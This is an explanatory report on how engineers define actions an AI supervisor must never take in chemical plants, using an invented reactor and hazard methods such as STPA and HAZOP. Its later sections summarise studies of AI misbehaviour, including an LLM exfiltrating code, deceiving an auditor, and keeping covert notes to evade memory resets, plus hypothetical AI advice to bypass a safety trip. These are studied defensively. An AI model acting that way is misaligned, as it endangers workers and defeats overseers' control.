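# Defining the actions an AI system must never take in safety-critical industry

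## What is an unacceptable action class?

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations hold large amounts of energy or toxic material inside vessels and pipes. The computers and networks that help contain it are called operational technology (OT). They read temperatures, pressures and flows, and open and close valves in response. For most of its history, OT has run mainly on fixed logic that one engineer wrote and another could read. AI systems that learn their behaviour from data, or that generate text and plans, don't come with readable logic that shows what they will do. Plants are nonetheless beginning to let them advise operators, change the targets that controllers follow and plan recovery from faults. The people responsible for a plant therefore have to decide in advance what an AI system must never do there.

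An unacceptable action class is a set of actions, defined by a shared description, that an AI system may not take whatever its goal or instructions. The description often includes plant conditions. For example, the class "any command that disables the high-temperature trip", where the trip is an automatic shutdown, covers switching the trip off, raising the temperature at which it acts and feeding it a false reading. It also covers methods nobody has thought of yet. Classes are needed because an AI system can compose new commands, and a list of banned commands stops only those on the list.

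An invented reactor, with invented figures, illustrates the terms. Operators fill a vessel, heat it, let a reaction run and empty it. The normal operating temperature is 80 °C. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter, so an overheated batch can produce heat faster than the cooling removes it. A high alarm sounds at 95 °C. At 110 °C an independent trip shuts off the heating and opens the cooling fully. The vessel's design limit is 130 °C. An AI supervisor monitors the batch and proposes changes to the setpoint, the temperature that a controller is set to maintain.

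### The layers of a plant, and where AI acts in them

A plant's lowest layer is its sensors and actuators, which in the invented reactor are a thermometer, a heating valve and a cooling valve. The regulatory control layer above them consists of conventional controllers that compare each measurement with its setpoint and move the valves to remove any difference. In the supervisory layer above that, operators, and increasingly software, choose the setpoints, answer alarms and start or stop batches.

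The safety instrumented system is separate from this stack and has its own sensors, logic and actuators. It brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, as with the trip at 110 °C. Plants also have interlocks, fixed logic that blocks or forces an action under a stated condition. For example, an interlock can keep the heating valve shut while the stirrer is stopped. Engineers count a safeguard as an independent protection layer only if it still works despite the fault that caused the danger and the failure of the other safeguards. An AI supervisor that could write to both the setpoint and the trip would end that independence, because one mistake could overheat the batch and remove the protection against overheating.

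Most AI in plants today gives advice. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, runs models at its Marl and Antwerp sites that recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything. Honeywell sells a control-room assistant that forecasts alarms. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, its warnings came 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports an average of 12 minutes over five forecast events for one unit at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas. These figures come from the supplier and its customers, and neither account gives the number of false warnings.

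Some AI systems already send commands to plant control systems. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let large language models (LLMs) change setpoints on a working air-handling plant in South Korea, of the kind that dries air for industrial dry rooms. The models brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs. In a simulation reported in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), an LLM set new purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes, while conventional controllers moved the valves.

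Other AI systems control equipment directly. At a synthetic-rubber materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI controller moves two valves on a distillation column, a job that operators used to do by hand because conventional automation could not manage it. *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account by the supplier, Yokogawa, says that the first run lasted 35 days in early 2022 and that the controller is still in use. Yokogawa (2025) also announced that several such agents control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. Their inputs and outputs are narrow, and both plants keep their separate safety functions in place.

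Fault recovery is the least proven of these uses. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM that proposes a way back to safe operation after a fault such as a blocked pipe or a failing valve. A separate program checks each proposal before it takes effect. If the LLM uses up a fixed number of attempts, control passes to a fallback that engineers designed beforehand. The paper provides two simulated test plants, one of them a stirred-tank reactor, but reports no performance figures.

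Official guidance describes more cautious uses of AI than these cases. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies. The document sorts AI uses by the Purdue Model, a common numbering of plant levels from field devices (0) to business networks (4 and 5). It places predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, where they work on data exported from the plant. Less than a year later, LLMs changed setpoints in Joo and Kim's live runs.

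No case here puts AI inside the safety instrumented system. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from a Norwegian research project on nuclear safety, Bye (2026) judges that the safety loop does not seem ready for AI-based methods. He allows one possible exception, a design that includes AI but whose safety claim rests entirely on the traditional equipment beside it.

### Action, state and outcome

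It is easy to run together a forbidden action, a forbidden plant state and a bad outcome. In the invented reactor they come apart like this:

| | Example | When engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | A command that bypasses the 110 °C trip | Before the command reaches any equipment |
| Forbidden state | Contents hotter than 110 °C | Once sensors measure it, or earlier by forecast |
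| Bad outcome | The vessel bursts and releases its contents | After the harm |

Everyone cares about the outcome, and engineers use it to decide how much protection a hazard deserves. But it is useless as a rule for a machine, because a program told "Do not burst the vessel" has nothing to test until the vessel has burst.

A rule about states is much better, because sensors can measure a state and a trip can respond to it. It also works regardless of what caused the problem. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, points out that a runaway reaction can escalate in the same way whether it began with an operator, a software defect or an AI decision. But by the time the thermometer reads 110 °C, the process has already changed, and closing the heating valve does not remove the heat already in the vessel.

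The action is the only thing that can be stopped before the plant's state changes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) formalizes this with an independent monitor $M(s_t, a_t, \Pi)$, which takes the system's state $s_t$, the proposed action $a_t$ and the set of rules $\Pi$, and returns ALLOW, HOLD or STOP. If the action is seriously prohibited in that state, the part of the system that executes commands must not carry it out.

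Checks on actions cannot prevent every hazard, though. A cooling pump can fail without any command from the AI supervisor. The supervisor can also do harm by failing to lower the setpoint when it should, which leaves a check on commands with nothing to block. Checking each command separately can also miss the combined effect of small steps. Raising the setpoint by 2 °C looks harmless, but eight such steps take the invented reactor from 80 °C to 96 °C, past its high alarm. Koelemij warns about such sequences, in which each action is acceptable alone but the combination is unsafe. Joo and Kim's software addresses this by limiting the size of each step, the change within an hour and the cumulative change.

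The same command can also be safe in one state and dangerous in another. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a temperature target within the permitted range that the plant cannot reach because its cooling is already at maximum. Rosenthal similarly describes pairs of setpoints that look reasonable but prove unsafe a few control cycles later. His remedy is to check each action by the states it would lead to. Before a proposal takes effect, software copies the simulated plant, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed setpoints and tests the result against nine limits. The forecast's accuracy depends on several assumptions, including that the disturbance in the incoming feed stays as it was when the copy was made.

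Engineers usually work back from the outcome to the state that leads to it, and then to the action that leads to that state. They use methods such as HAZOP, in which a team reviews what happens when each process variable deviates from its intended value, and STPA, which derives safety constraints from the ways control can be inadequate.

### Authority and capability

An AI system's authority is what it is permitted and technically able to change in the plant, while its capability is what it can work out. An LLM might explain in detail how to bypass the reactor's trip but be unable to do it, because its computer has no connection to the safety instrumented system. A crude optimiser that can write to the heating valve could ruin a batch without any understanding of chemistry.

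Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, writes that risk arises when authority and capability combine. He also says that authority creates risk and capability does not, which is a little too strong, because a more capable system is more likely to find a route into the plant that engineers left open by accident. Instructing an LLM to leave the trip alone withdraws its permission to act on the trip but not its technical ability to do so. So an engineer who wants to know a system's authority has to check both what its instructions allow and which commands the equipment will accept from it.

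An AI system can have different degrees of authority. An advisory system shows a recommendation on a screen. A supervisory system writes setpoints and leaves the valves to conventional controllers. A direct controller moves the valves. Koelemij observes that the path from a digital decision to a physical consequence gets shorter as authority grows, which leaves less time for anyone to notice a mistake.

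Systems can also move from advising operators to controlling equipment. At Yokkaichi, operators at first typed the AI controller's suggested valve positions into the control system by hand, and the controller took over the valves later. In Yokogawa's account, a manager recalls that operators phoned several times during the first 35 days to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Evonik is also developing a way to send its models' results automatically to plant control systems. Prohibitions that were adequate when the software only gave advice may not cover the commands it can send a year later.

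Advice can also cause harm. Bye defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant in real time, and includes the operators in it. By that definition, an AI system that advises an operator during a disturbance is inside the loop, even though it sends no commands. Suppose the thermometer on the invented reactor reads 108 °C, and an assistant tells the operator that the thermometer is faulty and that bypassing the trip would save the batch. If the operator believes this and bypasses the trip, the effect is the same as if the assistant had bypassed it.

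At least for the trip and other safety functions, an unacceptable action class should cover recommending the action as well as commanding it, because the operator may not catch a bad recommendation. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI misses, and can lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it. Because AI can also fabricate plausible answers, CISA concludes that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It suggests passing AI recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes, but that process suits a maintenance plan better than an urgent decision about a reactor at 108 °C. A warning that arrives 10 minutes before an alarm leaves the operator little time to check the reasoning behind it.

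### Never, not now, and not without approval

Some prohibitions are absolute. In the invented reactor, the AI supervisor may not disable the high-temperature trip in any state of the plant, for any reason. Other prohibitions apply only under stated conditions. The supervisor may normally raise the setpoint within the range for the batch, but not while the flow of cooling water is low. Other actions need approval. For example, the supervisor may propose starting a batch with a recipe that the plant has never run, but may not start it until an authorised person agrees.

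An unacceptable action class $C$ is a set of pairs $(s, a)$, where $s$ is the state of the plant and $a$ is a proposed command. A check blocks the command whenever the current pair is in $C$. An absolute prohibition pairs the command with every possible state, while a conditional prohibition pairs it only with the states that meet the condition. The check for a conditional prohibition can therefore be no more reliable than the measurements used to determine the plant's state. For an action that needs approval, a monitor like the one in *Just AI Governance* would naturally return HOLD.

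An absolute prohibition applies to the AI system, though people may be allowed to perform the same act. For example, technicians sometimes bypass a trip to test it, under a written permit and with other precautions in place. The AI supervisor has no such permit and cannot get one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* likewise says that no single list of prohibitions suits all systems and that each list must be justified in its own context of use.

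A prohibition is also different from a large penalty. An optimiser that loses points for overheating the batch will still overheat it if the gain in output is worth more points. With a prohibition, software first removes every forbidden command and only then ranks the rest by usefulness:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } U(a) \quad \text{subject to } (s, a) \notin C,$$

where $U(a)$ measures how useful the command is. No value of $U$ can bring a forbidden command back. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves a version of this result, and it is candid about the limit: the guarantee is relative to the rules as written, with no claim that the rules are complete. If the engineers forget a dangerous action, the check lets it through.

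### Red lines in AI policy

The closest concept to an unacceptable action class in public debate is the "red line". *AI red lines*, a March 2025 World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a council on AI, divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. Red lines on use restrict people, for example through a law limiting how they may use AI for video surveillance, and work mainly through penalties after a violation. A red line on behaviour restricts what the AI system itself does, even when fulfilling a legitimate request, and can be a design requirement that applies before deployment.

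An unacceptable action class is a behavioural red line for one plant. Russell and his co-authors want red lines to be clear, obviously justified and universal. Clarity is easier to achieve in a plant. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, shows how hard it is to define "power-seeking" precisely enough to test. "Any write to the trip's settings" is far easier to define, since engineers can list the settings. However, a plant's red lines are not universal. A rule against raising the setpoint while cooling water is low applies to one kind of process, and the right threshold may apply to only one vessel.

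The same post lists "operating critical infrastructure without human oversight" among unacceptable uses. That rule would bind the company that runs the plant, and its scope would depend largely on what counts as oversight, which the post does not define. The operators at Yokkaichi can stop the AI controller and return to normal control. Whether that is enough depends on people and staffing, so it cannot be determined by checking individual commands.

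Both texts say developers should show with high confidence, before deployment, that a system will not cross its red lines, but according to the OECD post, they probably cannot do this for many current LLM-based systems. Even without that proof, engineers at a plant can check every command the AI system sends to equipment, because it can move equipment only through the connections they give it. These checks do not cover the system's advice, which affects equipment only when a person acts on it.

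## How do engineers find the actions that must be ruled out?

Before engineers can design a check on an AI system's commands, they need to know which commands are dangerous and in what plant conditions. They use hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a plant could cause harm. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they examine the commands that people and machines give. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they examine process variables such as flow and temperature, and in a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they examine the parts that can break.

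To show these methods at work, suppose the invented reactor's last ingredient, a reagent, goes in through a feed valve in several charges, and each charge has to react before the next one starts. The AI supervisor sets the feed rate, and a conventional controller moves the valve to hold that rate. If unreacted reagent builds up and then reacts all at once, it releases heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

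### From losses to a map of control

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the observation that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced false signals when the landing legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

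An STPA team begins with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the invented reactor, these could be death or injury (L-1), damage to the plant (L-2) and a spoiled batch (L-3).

The team then names the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. "The stirrer motor fails" does not qualify, because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and a team that starts from causes easily overlooks others. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the purpose of the list is to define what unsafe means. They suggest a maximum of about seven to ten hazards. Two are enough for the invented reactor:

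- H-1: The contents are hotter than 110 °C. [L-1, L-2, L-3]
- H-2: The vessel holds more unreacted reagent than the cooling could handle if it all reacted at once. [L-1, L-2, L-3]

Engineers invert a hazard to get a system constraint, such as "the contents must not get hotter than 110 °C". They add another constraint in case that one fails, which is that if the contents do pass 110 °C, the plant must detect it and act to cool them. In the invented reactor, the trip meets this second constraint. The constraint does not mention a trip, because naming a solution this early can lead engineers to overlook a better one.

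Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what. The operators are at the top, followed by the AI supervisor, the conventional controllers, and finally the vessel and its valves. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. The safety instrumented system is to one side, with its own arrows to and from the vessel. Each controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the plant's state.

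Drawing the diagram can immediately expose a fault. Suppose the AI supervisor can set the feed rate but receives no signal from the stirrer. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists what any controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. This supervisor cannot observe the stirrer, so it cannot follow a rule about the stirrer, however carefully engineers word it.

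### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The team now takes each command in the diagram and looks for unsafe control actions. These are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas give four forms: the controller does not provide the command, provides it when it should not, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. For the command "set reagent feed rate", the invented reactor gives this table:

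| Form | Unsafe control action by the AI supervisor | Constraint on the AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not set the feed rate to zero when cooling fails [H-1] | Must set the feed rate to zero within 10 seconds of a cooling failure |
| Provided | Sets a feed rate above zero while the stirrer is stopped [H-2] | Must not set a feed rate above zero while the stirrer is stopped |
| Wrong timing or order | Starts a charge before the last one has reacted [H-2] | Must not start a charge until the last one has reacted |
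| Wrong duration | Keeps feeding after the full charge has gone in [H-2] | Must stop feeding once the full charge is in |

The 10-second figure is also invented. In their examples, Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" for such numbers and leave engineers to work them out.

When a command includes a number, engineers also need to ask whether it could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. A feed rate can be too high even when the stirrer is turning and the cooling works. Engineers therefore add another constraint to the "provided" row: the supervisor must not set a rate that produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

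The context has to describe the real state of the plant, such as "while the stirrer is stopped". It should not be "while the supervisor wrongly registers the stirrer as turning", because the mistaken reading is a cause, and the team looks for causes later. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action in the table even when a safeguard would catch it. An interlock may close the feed valve when the stirrer stops, but interlocks can fail, and nobody would deliberately design a supervisor that relies on one.

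Finding the contexts is the hard part. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes a systematic method, using train doors as the example. Analysts list the conditions that matter, such as whether the train is moving and whether it is at a platform. They then judge whether the command is safe in every combination of those conditions. In the invented reactor, three conditions determine whether it is safe to start a charge: whether the stirrer is turning, whether the cooling works and whether the last charge has reacted. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and starting a charge is safe in only one of them. With $n$ yes-or-no conditions there are $2^n$ combinations, so ten conditions give 1,024. Software can generate that many, but it cannot add a condition that the analysts overlooked.

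### Duties to act

The "not provided" row yields a duty to act, which a list of prohibitions cannot express. Suppose an unacceptable action class is a set of pairs $(s, a)$ of plant state and command. If the supervisor sends nothing when cooling fails, there is no command to compare with the set. Engineers could treat silence as an action, $\varnothing$, and forbid the pair (cooling failed, $\varnothing$). The definition would then cover this case, but blocking silence does not close a valve, so reagent would keep flowing at the last rate the supervisor set.

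Something therefore has to send the missing command. In the invented reactor, this could be an interlock that closes the feed valve when the cooling water stops flowing. Engineers need to record duties separately from prohibitions, assign each duty to equipment or people able to carry it out, and check the two lists for conflicts. For example, a seemingly cautious rule that the AI supervisor may not touch the feed rate during an alarm would block it from cutting the feed when cooling fails.

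The "wrong duration" row also contains a duty, because a feed rate stays in force until someone changes it. The designers could remove this duty by making each command deliver a fixed amount of reagent and then expire. The feed would then stop without further action from the supervisor.

Failures to act come up repeatedly when people and AI share control. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, used STPA to study how control passes between an operator and an AI system in a nuclear plant. Their unsafe control actions include the AI system failing to prompt the operator to take over when it shows signs of faults, and the operator failing to take over when prompted. Others involve acting too soon, such as taking control before understanding the state of the plant. They cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, a power station in the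 United States, where an incomplete switch of the control rods from automatic to manual let the power rise rapidly within about 40 seconds. Their analysis covers no particular reactor design and assumes that AI is suitable for the job in principle.

### Why would the AI system send the command?

The last step of STPA is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely, and all four could apply to the supervisor in the invented reactor. Its computer could fail and, on restarting, send an old feed rate again. Its decision method could be flawed, perhaps because its training data contained no stirrer stoppages. An operator could tell it to keep the batch on schedule. Or the supervisor's process model could be wrong, so that it registers the stirrer as turning because the motor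 is running, even though the coupling between motor and shaft has broken.

Analysts also look for cases in which the controller issues the correct command but the plant does not carry it out. For example, the supervisor sets the feed rate to zero, but the valve sticks open.

Loss scenarios often lead engineers to change the equipment rather than the rule. In the broken coupling scenario, the constraint stays the same, but a signal from the motor is not good enough to enforce it, so the engineers fit a sensor that measures the shaft's rotation.

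The team writes each constraint before asking why the AI system might break it, so the constraint applies whatever the cause, including causes nobody has found. This order is useful for AI because engineers who cannot read a neural network's logic can still work out that feeding into an unstirred vessel is dangerous. They do need some idea of the causes to choose the sensors and tests. For AI controllers, Mascherona and colleagues list gaps in training data, attention to less important tasks, and sensor noise that the system treats as real information as possible causes.

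### HAZOP and FMEA on the same reactor

The process-safety consultancy Primatech calls HAZOP the most commonly used method for analysing process hazards, in *Comparison of Process Hazard Analysis (PHA) Methods* (2017). Mocellin (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, counts it among the most structured. A facilitator leads a team of specialists through the plant's drawings, one section, or node, at a time. The team combines each process variable with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than", and for each combination it looks for causes and consequences. For the invented reactor's feed line, part of the worksheet could look like this:

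| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No flow | The feed tank is empty | The batch stalls |
| More flow | The feed valve sticks open | Unreacted reagent builds up |
| Reverse flow | Pressure in the vessel exceeds pressure in the feed line | Hot contents enter the feed tank |
| Other than reagent | An operator connects the wrong drum | An unplanned reaction starts |

The last two rows involve no command from the AI supervisor, so a team would not find them from the table for its feed command. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. An STPA team might still identify reverse flow while writing loss scenarios, but a HAZOP team would find it directly from the guide word "reverse".

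HAZOP can also improve the rules for the AI supervisor. The eight combinations did not cover the wrong drum. Once the team has found this hazard, it can add "the drum holds the right reagent" as a fourth condition for starting a charge, provided the plant has some way to check the drum.

HAZOP is weak at finding hazards in the design intent itself, because teams look for departures from that intent and assume it is safe. Suppose the invented reactor's designers programmed the stirrer to restart automatically after a stoppage. If reagent has collected in the still vessel, restarting the stirrer mixes it in all at once. The stirrer has done what its designers intended, so a team using the guide words has little reason to question the restart. An STPA team would list "start stirrer" as a command and ask in which contexts it is dangerous.

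Working node by node can also hide causes that affect the whole plant. A power cut could stop the stirrer and the cooling pump together, but a team that studied them on different days might treat each failure as isolated. Primatech advises adding "global nodes" that represent the whole process, so that teams consider such events.

In an FMEA, engineers list the ways each component can fail, then work out the effects of each failure and how it could be detected. The hypothetical reactor's thermometer could read too high, read too low or freeze at its last value. A reading frozen at 80 °C looks like good temperature control to both the operators and the AI supervisor. It also makes any conditional prohibition that depends on that thermometer unreliable. An FMEA therefore helps engineers decide which measurements a rule can rely on. STPA analysts can also find sensor faults, but they work backwards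 from unsafe commands, whereas FMEA analysts examine every component.

Engineers can combine FMEA with failure rates, which feed into companies' numerical risk targets, while STPA provides no such figures. But an FMEA of the thermometer, valve and stirrer would not reveal that the supervisor starts charges too early, because no component has failed.

### What comparisons of the methods found

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP and a version of FMEA, STPA found all the causal scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. For some of these comparisons, they cite presentations at STPA workshops.

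Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, point out that the claim comes without direct references. Their own results are less dramatic. At VTT, a Finnish research centre, three researchers applied STPA and two others applied HAZOP to the same system, a fleet of driverless vehicles that carry shipping containers on roads shared with trucks and pedestrians. Both teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios. Heikkilä and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between HAZOP's guide words and STPA's four forms of unsafe control action. Both lists include "early" and "late", and many of the dangers of autonomous operation came from commands sent at the wrong time or in the wrong order.

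They did find that STPA analysts always record the context of a dangerous command and consider whether the controller would know that its command had taken effect, which a HAZOP team may overlook. But STPA required a much deeper understanding of the method. The control structure was also hard to check because analysts deliberately leave out detail, so a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a missing element is a simplification or a mistake.

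Heikkilä and colleagues relied on the participants' judgement and did not count scenarios, so their study does not show how many scenarios either team missed. Counts would be hard to interpret anyway, since one HAZOP deviation such as "more flow" can correspond to several unsafe control actions. The study was small, with one system and five researchers, and the teams exchanged some ideas at the start. It still weakens the claim that STPA finds many more scenarios in every comparison. Heikkilä and colleagues conclude that STPA complements HAZOP and might replace it, and that more research is needed to decide which.

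There is a fairly strong case for using STPA together with HAZOP and FMEA for an AI supervisor. STPA starts with the commands, which a check can block, while HAZOP and FMEA supply plant conditions that the rules for those commands need to include.

### STPA applied to AI systems

Most published STPA work on advanced AI concerns AI companies, not industrial plants. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an LLM that runs experiments inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's code. He started from a threat model with 18 hazards, of which he shows four. He focused on one, the LLM sending sensitive data outside the company, and developed four unsafe control actions into loss scenarios.

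In one scenario, the team responsible for shutting down the system detects an attempted theft but delays because of commercial pressure. In another, the LLM persuades the human auditor that a malicious piece of work is trustworthy. Like the assistant that tells an operator to bypass the reactor's trip, this LLM would cause harm through a person, so a check on commands would not catch it.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. He bases this on a comparison with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, which its authors presented as a sketch, not an exhaustive account. No second team analysed the scenario by another method. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and he recommends a trial on a real system using information from its developers.

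He also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They identified defects, and according to the resulting report, doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is one of the few figures for what STPA yields in practice. But it is a hindsight judgement about service outages, and one of the report's two authors was Thomas, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

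In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They reconstructed the company from public documents and defined six losses and eight hazards. One of their unsafe control actions is a stop order that reaches the agent after it has produced harmful output. The order may be late because the people in charge recognised the problem but followed a slow decision procedure, or because the warning waited in a queue. An operator's order to stop an AI supervisor at a plant could come too late for the same reasons.

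They also used a method for studying how everyday variation gradually weakens safeguards. It suggested, for example, that staff might remove monitoring rules that had never caught anything while exceptions to the permissions accumulated. Each change would be reasonable on its own, but together they would leave less protection than the original design.

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use HAZOP partly because it assumes well-defined process sections with a clear design intent. The objection is fair for a software company, but a reactor's feed line has both. They acknowledge that they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice, and that an LLM drafted the candidate loss scenarios, which could have skewed what they considered.

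*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts that help analysts think of causes specific to AI. The work covers a simple loop with one controller and one controlled process, but not yet systems with several AI agents or AI that modifies its own training.

These studies show that STPA can produce plausible and specific findings about AI systems. None of them followed a system in use to check whether the analysis had identified the hazards that occurred.

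### No method proves that the list is complete

Leveson and Thomas call the four forms of unsafe control action "provably complete". Taken as a claim about the forms, this is reasonable: a controller either gives a command or does not, and if it does, the command, its timing or its duration can be wrong. But the number of cases a team has to examine is

$$4 \times \text{commands} \times \text{contexts},$$

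and the claim covers only the 4. The commands come from a diagram that people drew, and the contexts come from conditions they thought of. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different diagrams and different hazards.

AI makes the gap in the commands more serious. The invented reactor's diagram has no arrow from the AI supervisor to the trip, so a team that works through the arrows will never consider the action "disables the trip". But an LLM that found a password for the engineering workstation could still disable the trip. Analysts have to add such routes by asking what the system could gain access to, as well as what its designers meant it to command.

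Accident records do not show how much hazard analysis misses. Mocellin notes that the number of accidents has stayed roughly constant since 1980 while economic output has doubled, and sees this as evidence of better safety. In *Stpa*, Rodriguez and Díaz Moreno propose the method for process plants and point out that accidents continue despite alarms and safety instrumented systems. Neither observation distinguishes accidents that analysts failed to foresee from those they foresaw but nobody prevented.

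Tracing is one way to find some of the gaps in an analysis. In STPA, every constraint is linked to an unsafe control action, every unsafe control action to a hazard, and every hazard to a loss. If a team finds a dangerous command that matches no hazard, Leveson and Thomas advise it to consider whether a hazard is missing. A hazard with no commands listed against it should also be rechecked, because a command may be missing. Engineers can also use the links to find which rules to reconsider when the plant changes. However, tracing only tests whether the entries fit together, so it can't reveal a danger that is missing at every level.

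Independent review can find some of what tracing cannot. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. A company can also have two teams analyse the same system separately and compare their lists. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ dangers, with $m$ in common, a formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a rough total:

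$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one team finds 40 dangers, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 50 (40 × 30 ÷ 24). The teams have found 46 different dangers between them, which suggests that about four are missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every danger is equally easy to find. In practice, a danger that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other, so the true number missing is probably higher.

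The most effective method is to list the permitted actions and block everything else, so that engineers don't have to rely on a complete list of dangers. For the invented reactor, one permission, "start a charge only when the stirrer is turning, the cooling works and the last charge has reacted", replaces seven prohibited combinations. This method also blocks dangerous commands that nobody foresaw. If the engineers forget to permit a useful action, the plant loses some production, but that is usually much less serious than forgetting to prohibit a dangerous one.

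A list of permissions can still be wrong. For example, the list allows a charge to start when all three conditions are met, but this is dangerous if an operator has connected the wrong drum. Permissions can also be too broad. In one of Mylius's scenarios, an LLM that is supposed to lose its memory between tasks keeps notes for itself by making small changes to files it is allowed to edit. Engineers therefore still need hazard analysis to decide what goes on the list and under which conditions, though they now have to justify a limited number of permissions instead of imagining every possible danger. They must also make sure the list includes the commands the supervisor needs to carry out its duties. If "set the feed rate to zero" is missing for some state of the plant, the check will block the supervisor from stopping the feed in that state, even when it needs to.

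## When is an action forbidden outright rather than allowed with approval?

Hazard analysis gives engineers a list of dangerous commands and the plant conditions that make them dangerous. For each command, they then have to decide whether the AI system may never send it or may send it once an authorised person agrees. Banning too many commands outright can leave the system unable to help in an emergency, while operators who receive too many approval requests can start clicking through them without reading.

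### Five criteria

Severity is the worst outcome an action could plausibly lead to. A command that can at worst spoil a batch rarely needs an outright ban. But engineers can badly misjudge severity. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), a paper on the layer of protection analysis explained below, gives the example of Buncefield, a British fuel depot where a petrol tank overflowed. The paper argues that before the accident, most analysts would have expected a pool of burning petrol beside the tank. But a series of explosions started a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, but the accident happened early on a Sunday morning, and many people might have died on a working day.

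Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action. If the AI supervisor in the hypothetical reactor raises the temperature setpoint by mistake, it can lower the setpoint again and the contents will cool. But nobody can remove a charge of reagent once it has mixed with the reactor's contents. Some actions are reversible only for a while. Once the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, lowering the setpoint no longer helps.

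The third criterion is whether people are exposed. People may be near the equipment even in a highly automated plant. Bridges and colleagues advise analysts to assume that someone is there if operators respond to alarms by going to the equipment, or if the danger arises during step-by-step work such as running a batch. In one incident they mention, two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were all in the area at a shift change, trying to solve the same problem. The invented reactor runs in batches, so its engineers should assume that someone is standing beside it.

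Engineers also need to know how long a person has to intervene before harm occurs. If the reactor's contents warm by 1 °C a minute, operators have 15 minutes between the high alarm at 95 °C and the trip at 110 °C, but at 5 °C a minute they have three minutes. In that time they must notice the alarm, work out the cause and act.

The last criterion is whether the action weakens another safeguard. Bypassing the trip looks mild by the other criteria, because it hurts nobody at the time and an operator can reverse it by switching the trip back on. But while the trip is bypassed, the next mistake, whoever makes it, may have nothing to stop it. Weakening a safeguard that the plant depends on is therefore enough by itself to justify an outright ban.

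The other four criteria work in combination. An action that could cause severe, irreversible harm faster than a person could step in also deserves an outright ban. Approval suits an action that could be serious but leaves time to check it. For the invented reactor, the results might look like this:

| Command from the AI supervisor | Deciding factor | Rule |
|---|---|---|
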